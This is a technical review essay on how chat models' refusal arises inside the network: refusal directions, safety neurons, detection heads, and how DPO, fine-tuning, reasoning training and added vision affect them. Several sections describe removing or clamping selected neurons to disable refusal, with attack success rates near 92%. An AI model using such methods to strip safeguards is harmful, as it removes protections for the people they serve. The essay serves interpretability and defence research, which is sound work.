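Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, sketch three stages between a harmful request, such as how to make a bomb, and a chat model's refusal. First, the early and middle layers compute from the prompt whether to refuse. In the middle layers, the result appears in the residual stream along the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, and attention spreads this result to other tokens. Later layers then turn a strong enough signal into the words of a refusal, such as an opening apology. The second stage is the best understood, and safety neurons could take part in any of the three.

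### A neuron's push along the refusal direction

Usually only part of what an MLP neuron adds to the residual stream lies along the refusal direction. If r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, a neuron with activation a and output vector d moves the stream along it by

push = a × (d · r̂)

where d · r̂ is the component of the output vector along the refusal direction. A neuron with an activation of 2.0 and a component of 0.3 gives a push of 0.6, like neuron A in this invented example:

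| Neuron | Activation | Component | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 10.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| C | −2.0 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| D | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

Neuron B is by far the most active but barely affects refusal. Neuron C pushes towards refusal as strongly as Neuron A, because its activation and its component are both negative. Negative activations occur in practice. In four of the five Qwen3 models that Kazemi and colleagues studied, the neuron they used to control refusal had a strongly negative activation on harmful requests.

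Layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream's total along the refusal direction is the sum of the contributions so far from the starting vector, the attention heads and the neurons. The four neurons above contribute 0.7 together. In a real model, many tiny pushes can outweigh a few large ones. If each of Llama-2-7B's 352,256 neurons pushed by only 0.0001, the total would be about 35, roughly as much as 59 neurons like A.

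Siu and colleagues measured how much each attention and MLP block contributed to the refusal signal in four models. Attention blocks supplied most of the difference in that signal between harmful and harmless requests. The contributions of MLP blocks were more spread out, and some pushed against refusal. Yet to reproduce most of the effect of removing the refusal direction, the researchers had to intervene on 45 blocks, 32 of which were MLP blocks. This may be because a block can push hard towards refusal on every request, which affects whether the model refuses but does little to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

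The push also excludes a neuron's effects through later components. In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), an attention head that helps trigger refusal in Qwen3-8B accounted for less than 1% of the direct contribution to the output. But when the researchers disabled such a head in each of three models, most of the later heads they tested contributed less. A neuron with a push close to zero could have the same kind of influence.

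### Do attention heads detect harm and neurons pass it on?

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) use the push to assign roles to the parts of six chat models. They distinguish attention heads that detect harm, safety neurons that carry and strengthen the signal, and "refusal heads" that help produce the answer.

The analysis starts from 51 pairs of prompts that differ in as little as one word, such as requests to explain how to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. A detection head is an attention head that attends more from the last prompt token to the changed word when that word is harmful. If a head gives 30% of its attention to "bomb" but only 5% to "model", its score is the difference, 0.25. Most of the detection heads were in the early and middle layers.

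For the other two roles, the researchers let the model answer both prompts and average the residual stream over each answer. The difference between the two averages gives a refusal direction for each layer. They then rank heads and neurons by how much, on average, each one moves the residual stream along that direction during the answers to harmful prompts.

Part of this division of labour comes from how the researchers measured heads and neurons. Only heads could qualify as detectors, because the researchers never scored neurons on the prompt. The refusal direction also comes from finished answers, so it includes whatever distinguishes the text of a refusal from that of a helpful reply. A neuron that responds to the word "can't" after the model has written it could score highly without having caused the refusal. The neuron score also doesn't subtract the push during harmless answers, so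 a neuron that pushes just as hard during those answers could still qualify.

Interventions give better evidence. Switching off detection heads or safety neurons sharply reduced the refusal heads' push toward refusal, while switching off random heads or neurons did little. The neurons had the larger effect, but the comparison isn't very informative because the researchers switched off far more neurons than heads. They switched off up to 5% of heads and up to 3% of neurons, which in Llama-2-7B is about 50 heads and more than 10,000 neurons.

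Chu and colleagues also copied the detection heads' output from the neutral prompt into the run on the harmful one. In five models, this removed 20–35% of the difference in the refusal heads' push between the two prompts. Copying in the opposite direction produced 39–71% of the difference. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were only 0.7% and 18%. So in most of the models the detection heads feed the refusal heads, but much of the signal takes other routes. The test doesn't show what neurons do, because it changes and measures only heads. The evidence that safety neurons sit between the two sets of heads comes from switching the neurons off.

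### Can a single neuron detect harm?

Chu and colleagues give an architectural reason for not looking for detection neurons. An MLP neuron works on one token position at a time and can't compare tokens, so they argue it can't directly detect which word is harmful. Any safety-related activity in a neuron must then come from a safety signal already in the residual stream.

A neuron can't compare positions, but it can respond to the word "bomb" at that word's position without input from attention, because the residual stream there starts out as the vector for "bomb".

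At later positions, a neuron works on a stream that attention has already mixed, and it can combine pieces of information that are not safety signals on their own. Suppose attention has brought two facts to the last position of a prompt. The first entry of the stream is 1 if the user wants instructions, and the second is 1 if the text mentions a weapon. The third is always 1. A neuron with a gate row of (10, 10, −15) and an up row of (0, 0, 1) then behaves like this:

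| Request | Stream | Gate row · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make a bomb? | (1, 1, 1) | 5 | 4.97 |
| How do I make a cake? | (1, 0, 1) | −5 | −0.03 |
| When did the bomb fall? | (0, 1, 1) | −5 | −0.03 |

Neither fact alone means that the request is harmful. The neuron's activation is the first single quantity that represents whether it is. The neuron depends on attention for its input, but the neuron still detects the harmful request.

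Real neurons do draw on distant text in this way. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced the strongest activations of 128 random MLP neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B back to the words responsible. The eight preceding tokens explained these activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more and more of the influence came from further back.

The same paper contains a more direct example, a prompt in which a hurried user has lost track of some pills and Llama-3.1-8B sometimes recommends taking all of them. One group of 13 neurons responded to the word "pills". Switching the group off raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, though it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Across about 150 variants of the prompt, harmful advice was less common where this group had more influence, with a correlation of −0.70. This is a clear case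 of neurons that respond to a word in the request and help prevent a harmful answer, although it comes from one prompt and the group stood out among 20 that the researchers tested.

To detect a harmful request, a neuron needs some mechanism that mixes information across positions, but that mechanism doesn't have to be attention. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found working refusal directions in Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6, two models that carry information from token to token without attention.

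### What lies upstream of the refusal direction

Lee, Breck and Arditi used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, to look for the early causes of refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They calculated how sensitive the refusal signal at the last prompt token was to small changes in each entry of an early layer's residual stream. Together, these sensitivities form a gradient, g. A feature whose vector points along g should increase the refusal signal, even if it has no component along the refusal direction.

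The same idea applies to neurons. For small changes, an early neuron's indirect influence on refusal is roughly a × (d · g), the push formula with g in place of r̂. For example, a neuron with d · r̂ = 0 and d · g = 0.2 would have no direct push, but an activation of 2 would raise the later refusal signal by about 0.4.

The researchers wrote three harmless prompts that the model came close to refusing, then strengthened the highest-ranked features. For a request about running a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, these included features for infectious disease and death. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, they included features for scams and fakery. Adding one of these features at the prompt tokens made the model refuse, usually for a reason that matched the feature. With the scam feature, it declined to explain how to scam people. Adding the refusal direction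 to the same prompt also produced a refusal, but the model then said that charging for a service is legitimate.

This suggests that early features represent particular dangers and then feed a more general refusal signal. However, the study used only three handmade prompts and an arbitrarily chosen early layer. Strengthening a feature also shows only that it can trigger a refusal, not that the model normally relies on it. The model's stated reasons for refusing are even weaker evidence, because it may start to refuse and then write a justification that fits.

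*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separated features for harmful concepts from features tied to refusing. The refusal features had the stronger causal effect, and suppressing them limited the influence of the harm features, as one would expect if the harm features act earlier in the chain.

Models seem to differ in how much of their moral knowledge they use at this stage. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* swapped parts of the moral content of OLMo's activations between the requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Swapping more of this content changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single direction for harm was swapped. In Llama, refusal depended on broader moral content.

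### Where in the text refusal takes shape

Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's request to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the residual stream at the last token of the request with the residual stream at the last token of the whole prompt. They were most interested in the model's mistakes, when it refused a harmless request or complied with a harmful one.

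At the end of the request, the model's activations for harmful requests it went on to answer still resembled those for other harmful requests. After the formatting tokens, they resembled those for requests the model accepts. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the request therefore mainly reflect how harmful the request is, while those after the formatting tokens mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. A LessWrong post on the same work, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reports that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the formatting tokens were left out.

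To test the distinction causally, the researchers appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the residual stream along a direction for harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness result is convincing, but the refusal result is ambiguous. The researchers say in reply to a commenter that the refusal direction may directly promote words of refusal, and "No" is such a word. The model might therefore have kept answering "No" even if its judgement of harm had changed.

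In each chat model, the neuron that Kazemi and colleagues chose responded to harmful requests at the same late position, the formatting tokens before the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, it also responded at the harmful words. The word "murder" alone did not activate it when someone asked where to find a "murder of crows".

Kazemi and colleagues then looked at the same neurons in four Qwen3 base models. In three of the models, the neuron was active on the harmful words, such as "bomb". In the fourth, Qwen3-14B, it was active on the first tokens of the model's continuation. They conclude that safety training changes when these neurons are active more than it changes what they respond to.

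Part of this shift may come from how they searched. They scored neurons only at the chat models' formatting tokens and kept only those that were more active there on harmful requests. The selected neurons therefore had to be active at that position in the chat models, but did not have to be in the base models. Choosing neurons in the base models first and tracking them into the chat models would be a fairer test. The selection method does not as easily explain the activity on harmful words in the base models, which is further evidence that single neurons can respond to harmful content in a prompt.

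However, the neurons' role may not be specific to harmful requests. Across 20,000 samples of ordinary text, the chosen neurons in the four larger Qwen3 models responded most strongly to sexual or age-restricted material, even though forcing them to extreme values disabled many other kinds of refusal.

### From the signal to the words

At the end of the network, the model compares the residual stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Researchers can make the same comparison for one neuron's output vector, a technique called vocabulary projection:

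effect on a token's logit = a × (d · u)

where u is the token's vector. This ignores the rescaling before the last step. Sorting the vocabulary by d · u shows which tokens the neuron promotes most when its activation is positive.

Chen and colleagues did this for the top safety neurons in Llama-2-7B and found no words related to safety. One neuron promoted food-related words, another promoted conjunctions such as "and", and a third promoted closing brackets. By contrast, the output vectors of the toxic neurons in the 2024 study of GPT-2 did promote toxic words. The neurons in *Perturbation Probing* promote refusal words, but the researchers selected them partly for doing so.

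The finding that copying these neurons' activations makes answers safer still holds despite the absence of safety words. The change score ignores output vectors, so it does not favour neurons that promote "Sorry". In addition, training with (IA)³ could only turn existing neurons up or down, including those that promote food words and brackets.

Such neurons could still produce a refusal in several ways. If training made a neuron less active, its effect comes from the words it stopped promoting. A neuron can also shift the model's activations along the refusal direction without promoting any refusal word itself, and later layers then convert that shift into text. This is less likely for the neurons that Chen and colleagues list, most of which have few layers after them.

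Small effects could also add up. If each of the 20,000 safety neurons raised the logit of "Sorry" by 0.001, the word might not appear near the top of any neuron's list of promoted words, but together they would raise its logit by 20. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they found which neurons affect safety but not how. To test whether the neurons together promote refusal words directly, one could multiply each neuron's change in activation by its output vector, add up the results, and project the total onto the vocabulary.

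## Do safety neurons exist before safety training and survive later training?

Base models already contain neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, so safety training doesn't have to create that distinction from nothing. It is less certain that the same neurons produce refusals in the chat model. Parts of the refusal mechanism also seem to survive further training, even in models that have started to answer harmful requests, but most of the evidence is indirect.

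### Harm-sensitive neurons in base models

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* searched eight chat models and their base versions for neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. It found them in similar layers in both versions. In Llama-3.2-1B, the last three layers held 82% of the base model's top 200 neurons, close to the share in the chat model. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share was 73% in the base model and 58% in the chat model. However, as noted earlier, this method also selects late-layer neurons for unrelated tasks.

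The researchers then switched off the selected neurons in each model. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Base, before | Base, after | Chat, before | Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 0 | 43 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 8 | 58 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 2 | 89 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 3 | 73 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 3 | 97 | 26 |
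| Qwen2.5-3B | 14 | 11 | 93 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 16 | 83 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35 | 21 | 66 | 5 |

The paper concludes that the intervention makes no meaningful difference to refusal in base models. This is hard to judge for the small base models, which almost never refused even before the intervention. The two largest refused noticeably less after it. On average, the intervention removed about a third of the base models' refusals and about three quarters of the chat models', so there is a real difference between the two groups, but it is less clear-cut than the paper suggests.

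In one example, base Llama-3.2-1B only repeated the question when asked how to pick a lock. With the selected neurons switched off, it called lock picking a skill people can learn, and with them amplified, it began to recommend a method. The chat version refused, complied when its selected neurons were switched off, and refused again when they were amplified. Herring and colleagues conclude that safety training gives an existing structure a new function.

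This conclusion holds better for layers than for neurons. Only 17 of the top 200 neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B were also in the base model's top 200, compared with 28 in Qwen2.5-3B. Two random sets of 200 neurons from the Llama model's last three layers would share about two, so the overlap is larger than chance, but around nine in ten of the neurons are different. The paper says in an appendix that fine-tuning largely replaces the individual neurons.

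Even that may overstate the replacement. The paper's default selection uses only eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, so the ranking could change considerably with different prompts, even in the same model. Comparing two lists made from different prompts in one model would show how much of the turnover comes from noise.

Kazemi and colleagues tracked individual neurons, which avoided the problem of comparing lists. They took the neuron that could disable refusal in each of four Qwen3 chat models and examined the same neuron in the base version, where, as described earlier, it was already active on harmful requests. To test whether it also distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, they added "I" to each prompt as the first word of an answer. They then recorded the neuron's most negative activation at any token, because these neurons have negative activations on harmful requests.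 The values for harmful requests and everyday instructions were largely separate before any safety training.

### Base models that already refuse

A neuron can be connected to refusal in a base model only if that model can refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, tested three base models on 100 harmful requests and found that they refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. It counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so it probably missed some.

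The much lower refusal rates in the table above may come partly from how the researchers presented the requests. The post formatted requests as a conversation with an assistant, where a refusal is a plausible next reply. A base model given only a question may well continue with more questions. One of the post's authors reports in a comment that the older base model Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a simple conversation format. It refused all of them when the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of those refusals claimed that the model was unable to help.

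The post also tested whether base and chat models refuse in the same way. It computed a refusal direction in each version from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then tested both directions in the base model. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-1.5-0.5B, adding either direction made the base model refuse more, and removing it almost eliminated refusal. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than finding a neuron that merely responds to harm, because it links the activity to the base model's behaviour.

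In LLaMA-1-7B, by contrast, removing the directions did not stop the base model from refusing, although adding them still produced refusals. The base model's refusals were also short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, came with long moral explanations. Later training may have changed this model's refusal mechanism more than it strengthened it.

One possible reason is that Meta trained LLaMA-1 on text from before ChatGPT's release, while newer base models have probably seen many chatbot refusals during pretraining. Commenters on the post point out that Qwen2's developers reported including synthetic text and instructions with answers in its pretraining data. If developers prepared the data for later Qwen models similarly, the Qwen3 "base" models that Kazemi and colleagues studied had already learned from material resembling chat training. Those models' neurons would then be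 weak evidence about what a model learns from ordinary text. ChatGPT's output can't fully explain why base models refuse, though, since LLaMA-1 refused about half of the harmful requests without having seen it.

### Does training connect existing neurons to refusal?

Herring et al. and Kazemi et al. reach much the same conclusion, that safety training connects refusal to neurons that already respond to harm. A simpler explanation is that their methods find neurons sensitive to harmful topics. To predict text about bombs, drugs or murder, a base model needs neurons that respond to those subjects, and it probably has many. If training changes little about what each neuron responds to, almost any harm-sensitive neuron in the chat model will also be harm-sensitive in the base model.

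The neurons that Kazemi and colleagues studied affect refusal in the chat models. Sensitivity to topic alone would not give them this effect. But the researchers produced it by forcing each neuron to an extreme value, which doesn't show that the neuron's normal activity makes the model refuse.

Researchers could judge how remarkable this result is by counting the neurons in the base model that separate harmful requests from everyday instructions equally well. If there are thousands, it is not surprising that a refusal neuron is among them. Everyday instructions also rarely mention weapons or drugs, so a neuron that responds to those topics would separate the two kinds of prompt without recognising harmful intent. Kazemi and colleagues tested their neurons in chat models on harmless requests designed to look harmful. The same test in the base models would be more informative.

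Chen and colleagues also conclude that safety neurons are common in base models. This follows partly from their training method, (IA)³, which only rescales activations, so any neuron they find after safety training already existed before it.

In their copying experiment, writing the DPO model's activations into a base model made its answers much safer, even though all its later layers kept their original weights. A base model can therefore turn suitable neuron activity into safer text before any safety training. The experiment doesn't show that the base model produces such activity by itself on harmful requests, and its high cost scores suggest that it often doesn't.

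The evidence suggests that models are sensitive to harm and have some ability to refuse before safety training. In at least two models, the same direction controls refusal before and after that training. But researchers have not shown that the individual neurons responsible for refusal in a chat model had the same or a related function in the base model.

### What DPO does to toxic neurons

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines what preference training does to neurons that already have a recognisable function, in this case promoting toxic text. The team studied GPT-2 Medium, a small base model that readily continues some prompts with insults and swearing. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the residual stream, then selected the 128 MLP neurons whose output vectors were closest in direction to the classifier's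 weights. Many of these neurons promoted swear words or insults.

DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.21 but barely changed its weights. Lee and colleagues compared the weights before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, and every comparison gave more than 0.99. The toxic neurons kept their output vectors but became less active, because small changes throughout the network had shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that activated them. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it, and they could restore the toxicity by reactivating these neurons. They say the published version of the paper also covers Llama-2-7B.

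Quieting the toxic neurons explains only part of DPO's effect, as described earlier, so later analyses looked for the rest. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* found that DPO also adds signals that oppose toxicity. Yang and colleagues then measured, for every MLP neuron in four models, whether DPO's change to its activation moved the residual stream towards or away from toxicity.

A neuron can reduce toxicity by activating less if its output vector points towards toxicity, or more if the vector points away from it. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons changed in one of these ways while the rest pushed towards toxicity, so DPO's benefit was the difference between two large, opposing effects.

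To test this, the researchers set chosen neurons in the original models to their average activations after DPO. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores, where lower is better.

| Model | Original | 256 most toxic neurons changed | All helpful neurons changed | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
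| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, changing all the helpful neurons gave about 85% of DPO's improvement. In GPT-2 and Mistral, changing them worked better than DPO. This is less surprising given that the set excludes every neuron that DPO moved in the wrong direction. The result is also not evidence of a compact mechanism, since the set contains 239,460 neurons in Llama, about half the total.

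Yang and colleagues also found that neurons' output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after DPO, although the training was free to change them. Each neuron therefore still writes to the residual stream in almost the same direction, so comparing its activation before and after DPO makes sense even without (IA)³. This helps with one limitation of the work on safety neurons, but the vectors may change too much for such a comparison during the longer and broader training that companies use for commercial chat models.

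### Five runs from the same starting point

Chen and colleagues trained the model five times from different random seeds, and the resulting sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%. The correlation between their rankings was also above 95%. Two random sets of 20,000 neurons in Llama-2-7B would overlap by only 5.7%, so the method finds nearly the same neurons each time.

But this was a mild test, because all the runs started from the same base model and used the same data, and (IA)³ let training adjust only one factor per neuron. If these factors all started at 1, as they normally do, the seed could change little more than the order of the training examples.

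The change score makes agreement easier still. If one leaves aside changes passed on from earlier layers, the score of a neuron under (IA)³ is

change score ≈ change in factor × typical activation before scaling

The typical activation comes mostly from the base model and is nearly the same in every run. If a neuron has a typical activation of 2 and its factor changes by 0.03 in one run and 0.05 in another, its scores are 0.06 and 0.10, both well above the cutoff of about 0.035. A neuron with a typical activation of 0.1 would need its factor to change by at least 0.35 to qualify. Very active neurons could therefore appear on all five lists even if training changed their factors by quite different amounts each time.

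A stronger test would vary the preference data or allow all the weights to change, then check whether the neurons from one run still restored safety in another.

### Fine-tuned models and reasoning models

Developers often adapt chat models to fields such as medicine or mathematics. A 2026 security study found that safety neurons kept their effect in fine-tuned and distilled models related to the one where researchers first located them. Such models can still behave much less safely than the original.

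In the talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Wang (2025) argued that later training masks safety without erasing it. The evidence comes from Li, Si and colleagues (2026), who studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*. They began with two models that DeepSeek made by training smaller Llama and Qwen models on reasoning from its larger R1 model. On one set of harmful requests, the Llama version gave harmful answers to 33% and the Qwen version to 45%.

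Changing the prompt alone made both models safer. When the researchers added examples of refusals, the share of harmful responses fell to 17% and 23%. Other prompts, such as reminders to behave responsibly, had smaller effects. As safety improved, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 5 to 13 percentage points. Because the models could still refuse in the right context, and reasoned worse when they were safer, the researchers suspected that the reasoning mechanism was suppressing the safety mechanism.

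They tested this by removing parts of the models that mattered for reasoning, which they identified with a score based on the size of weights and inputs. They removed the parts that scored in the top 40% for reasoning problems, except those also in the top 30% for a safety data set. Both models became clearly safer, while removing a random 20% made no difference.

The experiment is suggestive, but it has several weaknesses. The paper calls the removed parts neurons, although the score applies to individual weights. The researchers removed at least 10% of the weights they scored, even if the reasoning list contained the whole safety list, which is a very large intervention. The random removal is a poor comparison because it didn't spare the weights important for safety. A model that can no longer reason might also give fewer harmful answers simply because it gives fewer useful ones. The researchers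 chose the two percentages using the pruned models' results on one of the safety tests, so the improvement on that test may be larger than it would be on new requests.

It is also unclear what there was to mask in these two models. According to the paper, DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models did not start from safety-trained models. If so, their ability to refuse must have come from pretraining or the reasoning data, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether safety neurons survive later training. The result would fit the finding that base models can already refuse.

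OpenThinker-7B is a better case, since its developers started from a safety-trained Qwen chat model. It gave harmful answers to 43% of requests. Li and colleagues reduced this to zero with 300 steps of light training that moved the model's activations on harmful requests towards those of a pruned copy. Mathematics scores fell by only 2 points. The same training reduced harmful answers from 66% to 6% in a medical model and from 47% to 3% in a financial one.

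Such quick recovery would be expected if the safety mechanism were still there, but it isn't proof, because a short course of training might also teach a capable model to refuse from scratch. For a more direct test, researchers could find the safety neurons in the original Qwen chat model and check whether they still respond to harmful requests in OpenThinker. If they do, and restoring their earlier activity brings back refusal without further training, masking would be the better explanation. If they no longer respond, reasoning training must have changed the mechanism itself.

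### From text to images

Adding vision to a language model is another kind of later training. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* tested whether ten vision-language models use the same neurons to refuse harmful text and harmful images. Six are existing language models with an added image encoder, and the other four were built for both kinds of input.

To isolate the effect of images, the researchers paired each of 2,417 harmful pictures with the same neutral request for detailed steps to perform the activity shown. They then ran the search that had found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model for text. For images, it found between zero and nine per model, even though this time it examined more parts of each model.

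The researchers compared the two groups of neurons on requests that they had not used in either search. The table gives averages across the models. Two models had no visual safety neurons, so the last column covers eight models.

| Test | Refused before | Text neurons switched off | Visual neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question, with various images or none | 92% | −43 points | +1 point |
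| Neutral question with a harmful image | 65% | −20 points | +5 points |

The middle column is better evidence on the paper's question than the neuron counts. Switching off neurons selected only on text removed about three in ten refusals of harmful images, and reduced them in nine of the ten models. So the models reuse part of their text mechanism for images. But most refusals of images survived, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

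The few visual neurons seem tied to the pictures used to find them. Switching them off reduced refusals by 3 to 40 points on similar pictures but had little consistent effect on new ones. About 83% of the harmful pictures came from a single collection, so the search may have picked up features specific to that collection.

The models may still have a mechanism for visual safety, even though the search found so few neurons. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures in the search set, yet none of its neurons passed the test. The search measures one neuron at a time, so it would miss a mechanism in which hundreds of neurons each make a tiny difference. There was almost no refusal to explain in GLM-4.1V, which also had no visual safety neurons but refused only about 6% of the pictures.

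The paper offers further evidence that visual safety is more spread out than text safety. The researchers removed sets of directions from the residual stream in one layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Removing five directions chosen for text lowered refusal of harmful text by 5 points, and removing 100 lowered it by only 7. For images, removing five directions lowered refusal by 33 points, and removing 50 lowered it by 53. The researchers infer that text safety occupies about five directions and visual safety at least 50.

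The figure for text is doubtful because removing those five directions barely affected refusal, while switching off the text safety neurons in the same model cut refusal of direct harmful questions by 72 points. The directions therefore seem to exclude most of the text mechanism, and the number at which their small effect levels off is a poor measure of the mechanism's size. The visual result is stronger, but removing fifty random directions also cut refusal of images by 25 points, so part of the effect may arise because visual refusals are easy to disrupt.

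The study also does not establish that text safety neurons survived the addition of vision, because it searched only the finished vision-language models. To test this, researchers would have to run the same search on the language models that developers used to build the six adapted models, and compare the neurons position by position.

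## Are safety neurons the same across prompts and kinds of harm?

Researchers find safety neurons using anything from eight harmful requests to several hundred. These neurons usually affect refusal of new requests too, but the same method often finds a noticeably different set when researchers start from different requests. Both findings can be true because more than one set of neurons can control the same refusals. Few studies have examined whether each kind of harm has its own neurons.

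### Do neurons found on one set of requests work on another?

Safety neurons are mostly the same across prompts and kinds of harm. Chen and colleagues ranked neurons on one data set, and copying those neurons' activations made answers safer on four others. Kazemi and colleagues ranked neurons on 128 harmful requests, then used 191 others from HarmBench to choose one neuron per model and the value to set it to. The attack success rate averaged 91.8% on those 191 requests and 91.7% on JailbreakBench requests they had not used. The largest drop in any of the seven models was about six percentage points.

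Neurons selected on one set of requests can also be used to strengthen refusal on another. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, used 200 HarmBench requests to select neurons, then held them at their average activations on harmful requests. With this defence, attacks built from a different collection, AdvBench, had an average success rate of at most 2%. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* selected neurons on requests from three collections, and switching them off also reduced refusal on a fourth.

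These collections are fairly similar, though. Kazemi and colleagues removed nine of HarmBench's 200 requests because they overlapped with JailbreakBench. Most of the requests are short and openly harmful, so success on a new collection is weak evidence of success on requests whose harm is subtle or depends on context.

### Would other prompts select the same neurons?

Li and colleagues tested this directly. They took the weight-row method of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues and ran it on ten sets of 200 harmful requests, each covering many kinds of harm. They then calculated

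overlap = neurons on all ten lists / neurons on at least one list

They also repeated the calculation after removing every neuron that the method selected on ordinary, harmless instructions.

| Model | Overlap | Overlap without neurons also selected on harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.14 |

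Li and colleagues describe the overlap as low to moderate, but their measure is strict. Suppose ten lists of 1,000 neurons have 900 neurons in common, and each list also has 100 that appear on no other list. Any two lists share 90% of their neurons, yet the overlap of all ten is only 900 / 1,900, or 0.47. The figures in the middle column could therefore reflect fairly close agreement.

The last column is harder to explain this way. If the lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.16 means the neurons common to all ten make up at most two thirds of each list, and possibly as little as 17%. Much of the original agreement came from neurons that matter for processing any text, so a list of neurons can be stable without being specific to safety.

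The overlap depended more on the source of the requests than on which requests the researchers sampled from it. Nine of the ten sets were samples from the same collection. In Llama-3-8B, adding the last of these nine to the comparison lowered the overlap by only 3.3%. When the researchers instead added the set from a different source last, the overlap fell by 23.7%. *Perturbation Probing* may have found such close agreement between random halves of its prompts because both halves came from the same pool.

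Li and colleagues compared the lists without testing whether each one controls refusal equally well. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* provides evidence on this from two sets of neurons, one selected with eight harmful and eight harmless prompts and the other with 100 of each. The table, calculated from the paper's refusal rates, shows the percentage of each model's refusals that disappeared when the researchers switched off the selected neurons.

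| Model | Selected with 8 + 8 prompts | Selected with 100 + 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53 | 62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92 | 90 |

The researchers used the larger set for statistical stability, but using the smaller one removed a greater share of refusals in five of the eight models. The gap was widest in Llama-3.1-8B, which still refused 5% of requests in one test and 34% in the other. Some of the other comparisons are unreliable because the unaltered models' refusal rates also differed between the two tests. But in Llama-3.1-8B those rates were almost the same (89% and 90%), so the choice of prompts is the most likely explanation there. The two sets differ in both size and content, and the experiment can't show which of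 these made the difference.

Chen and colleagues varied the data more, training models on seven preference datasets and ranking the neurons separately for each. Two datasets covered safety, two helpfulness, two reasoning, and one extracting information from text. The safety and helpfulness rankings correlated strongly with each other, but much less with the rankings for reasoning and information extraction.

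The change score's bias towards very active neurons could have made all seven rankings look alike. The weaker correlations suggest that the training data matters too. But if a helpfulness ranking resembles a safety ranking, close agreement between two safety rankings doesn't show that the neurons they share are specific to safety.

### What single refusal neurons respond to

Kazemi and colleagues looked for themes in the neurons that could disable refusal by reading the passages of ordinary text where each neuron's activation was most positive or most negative. Harmful requests push a neuron's activation towards one of these extremes.

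| Model | Text at the extreme that harmful requests push towards | Text at the opposite extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Drug names, code libraries, technical specifications | Privacy policies and other restrictions on information |
| Qwen3-4B | Pornography and sexual assault | Travel tips, food blogs and other everyday writing |
| Qwen3-8B | Explicit sexual material | No clear theme |
| Qwen3-14B | Adult and regulated material | Warnings and disclaimers |
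| Llama-3.1-70B | Organised crime, with words such as "conspired" | Single crimes described by victims or witnesses |

The neuron in Qwen3-32B also responded most to explicit sexual material, while the one in Llama-3.1-8B responded to many kinds of age-restricted and legally regulated content.

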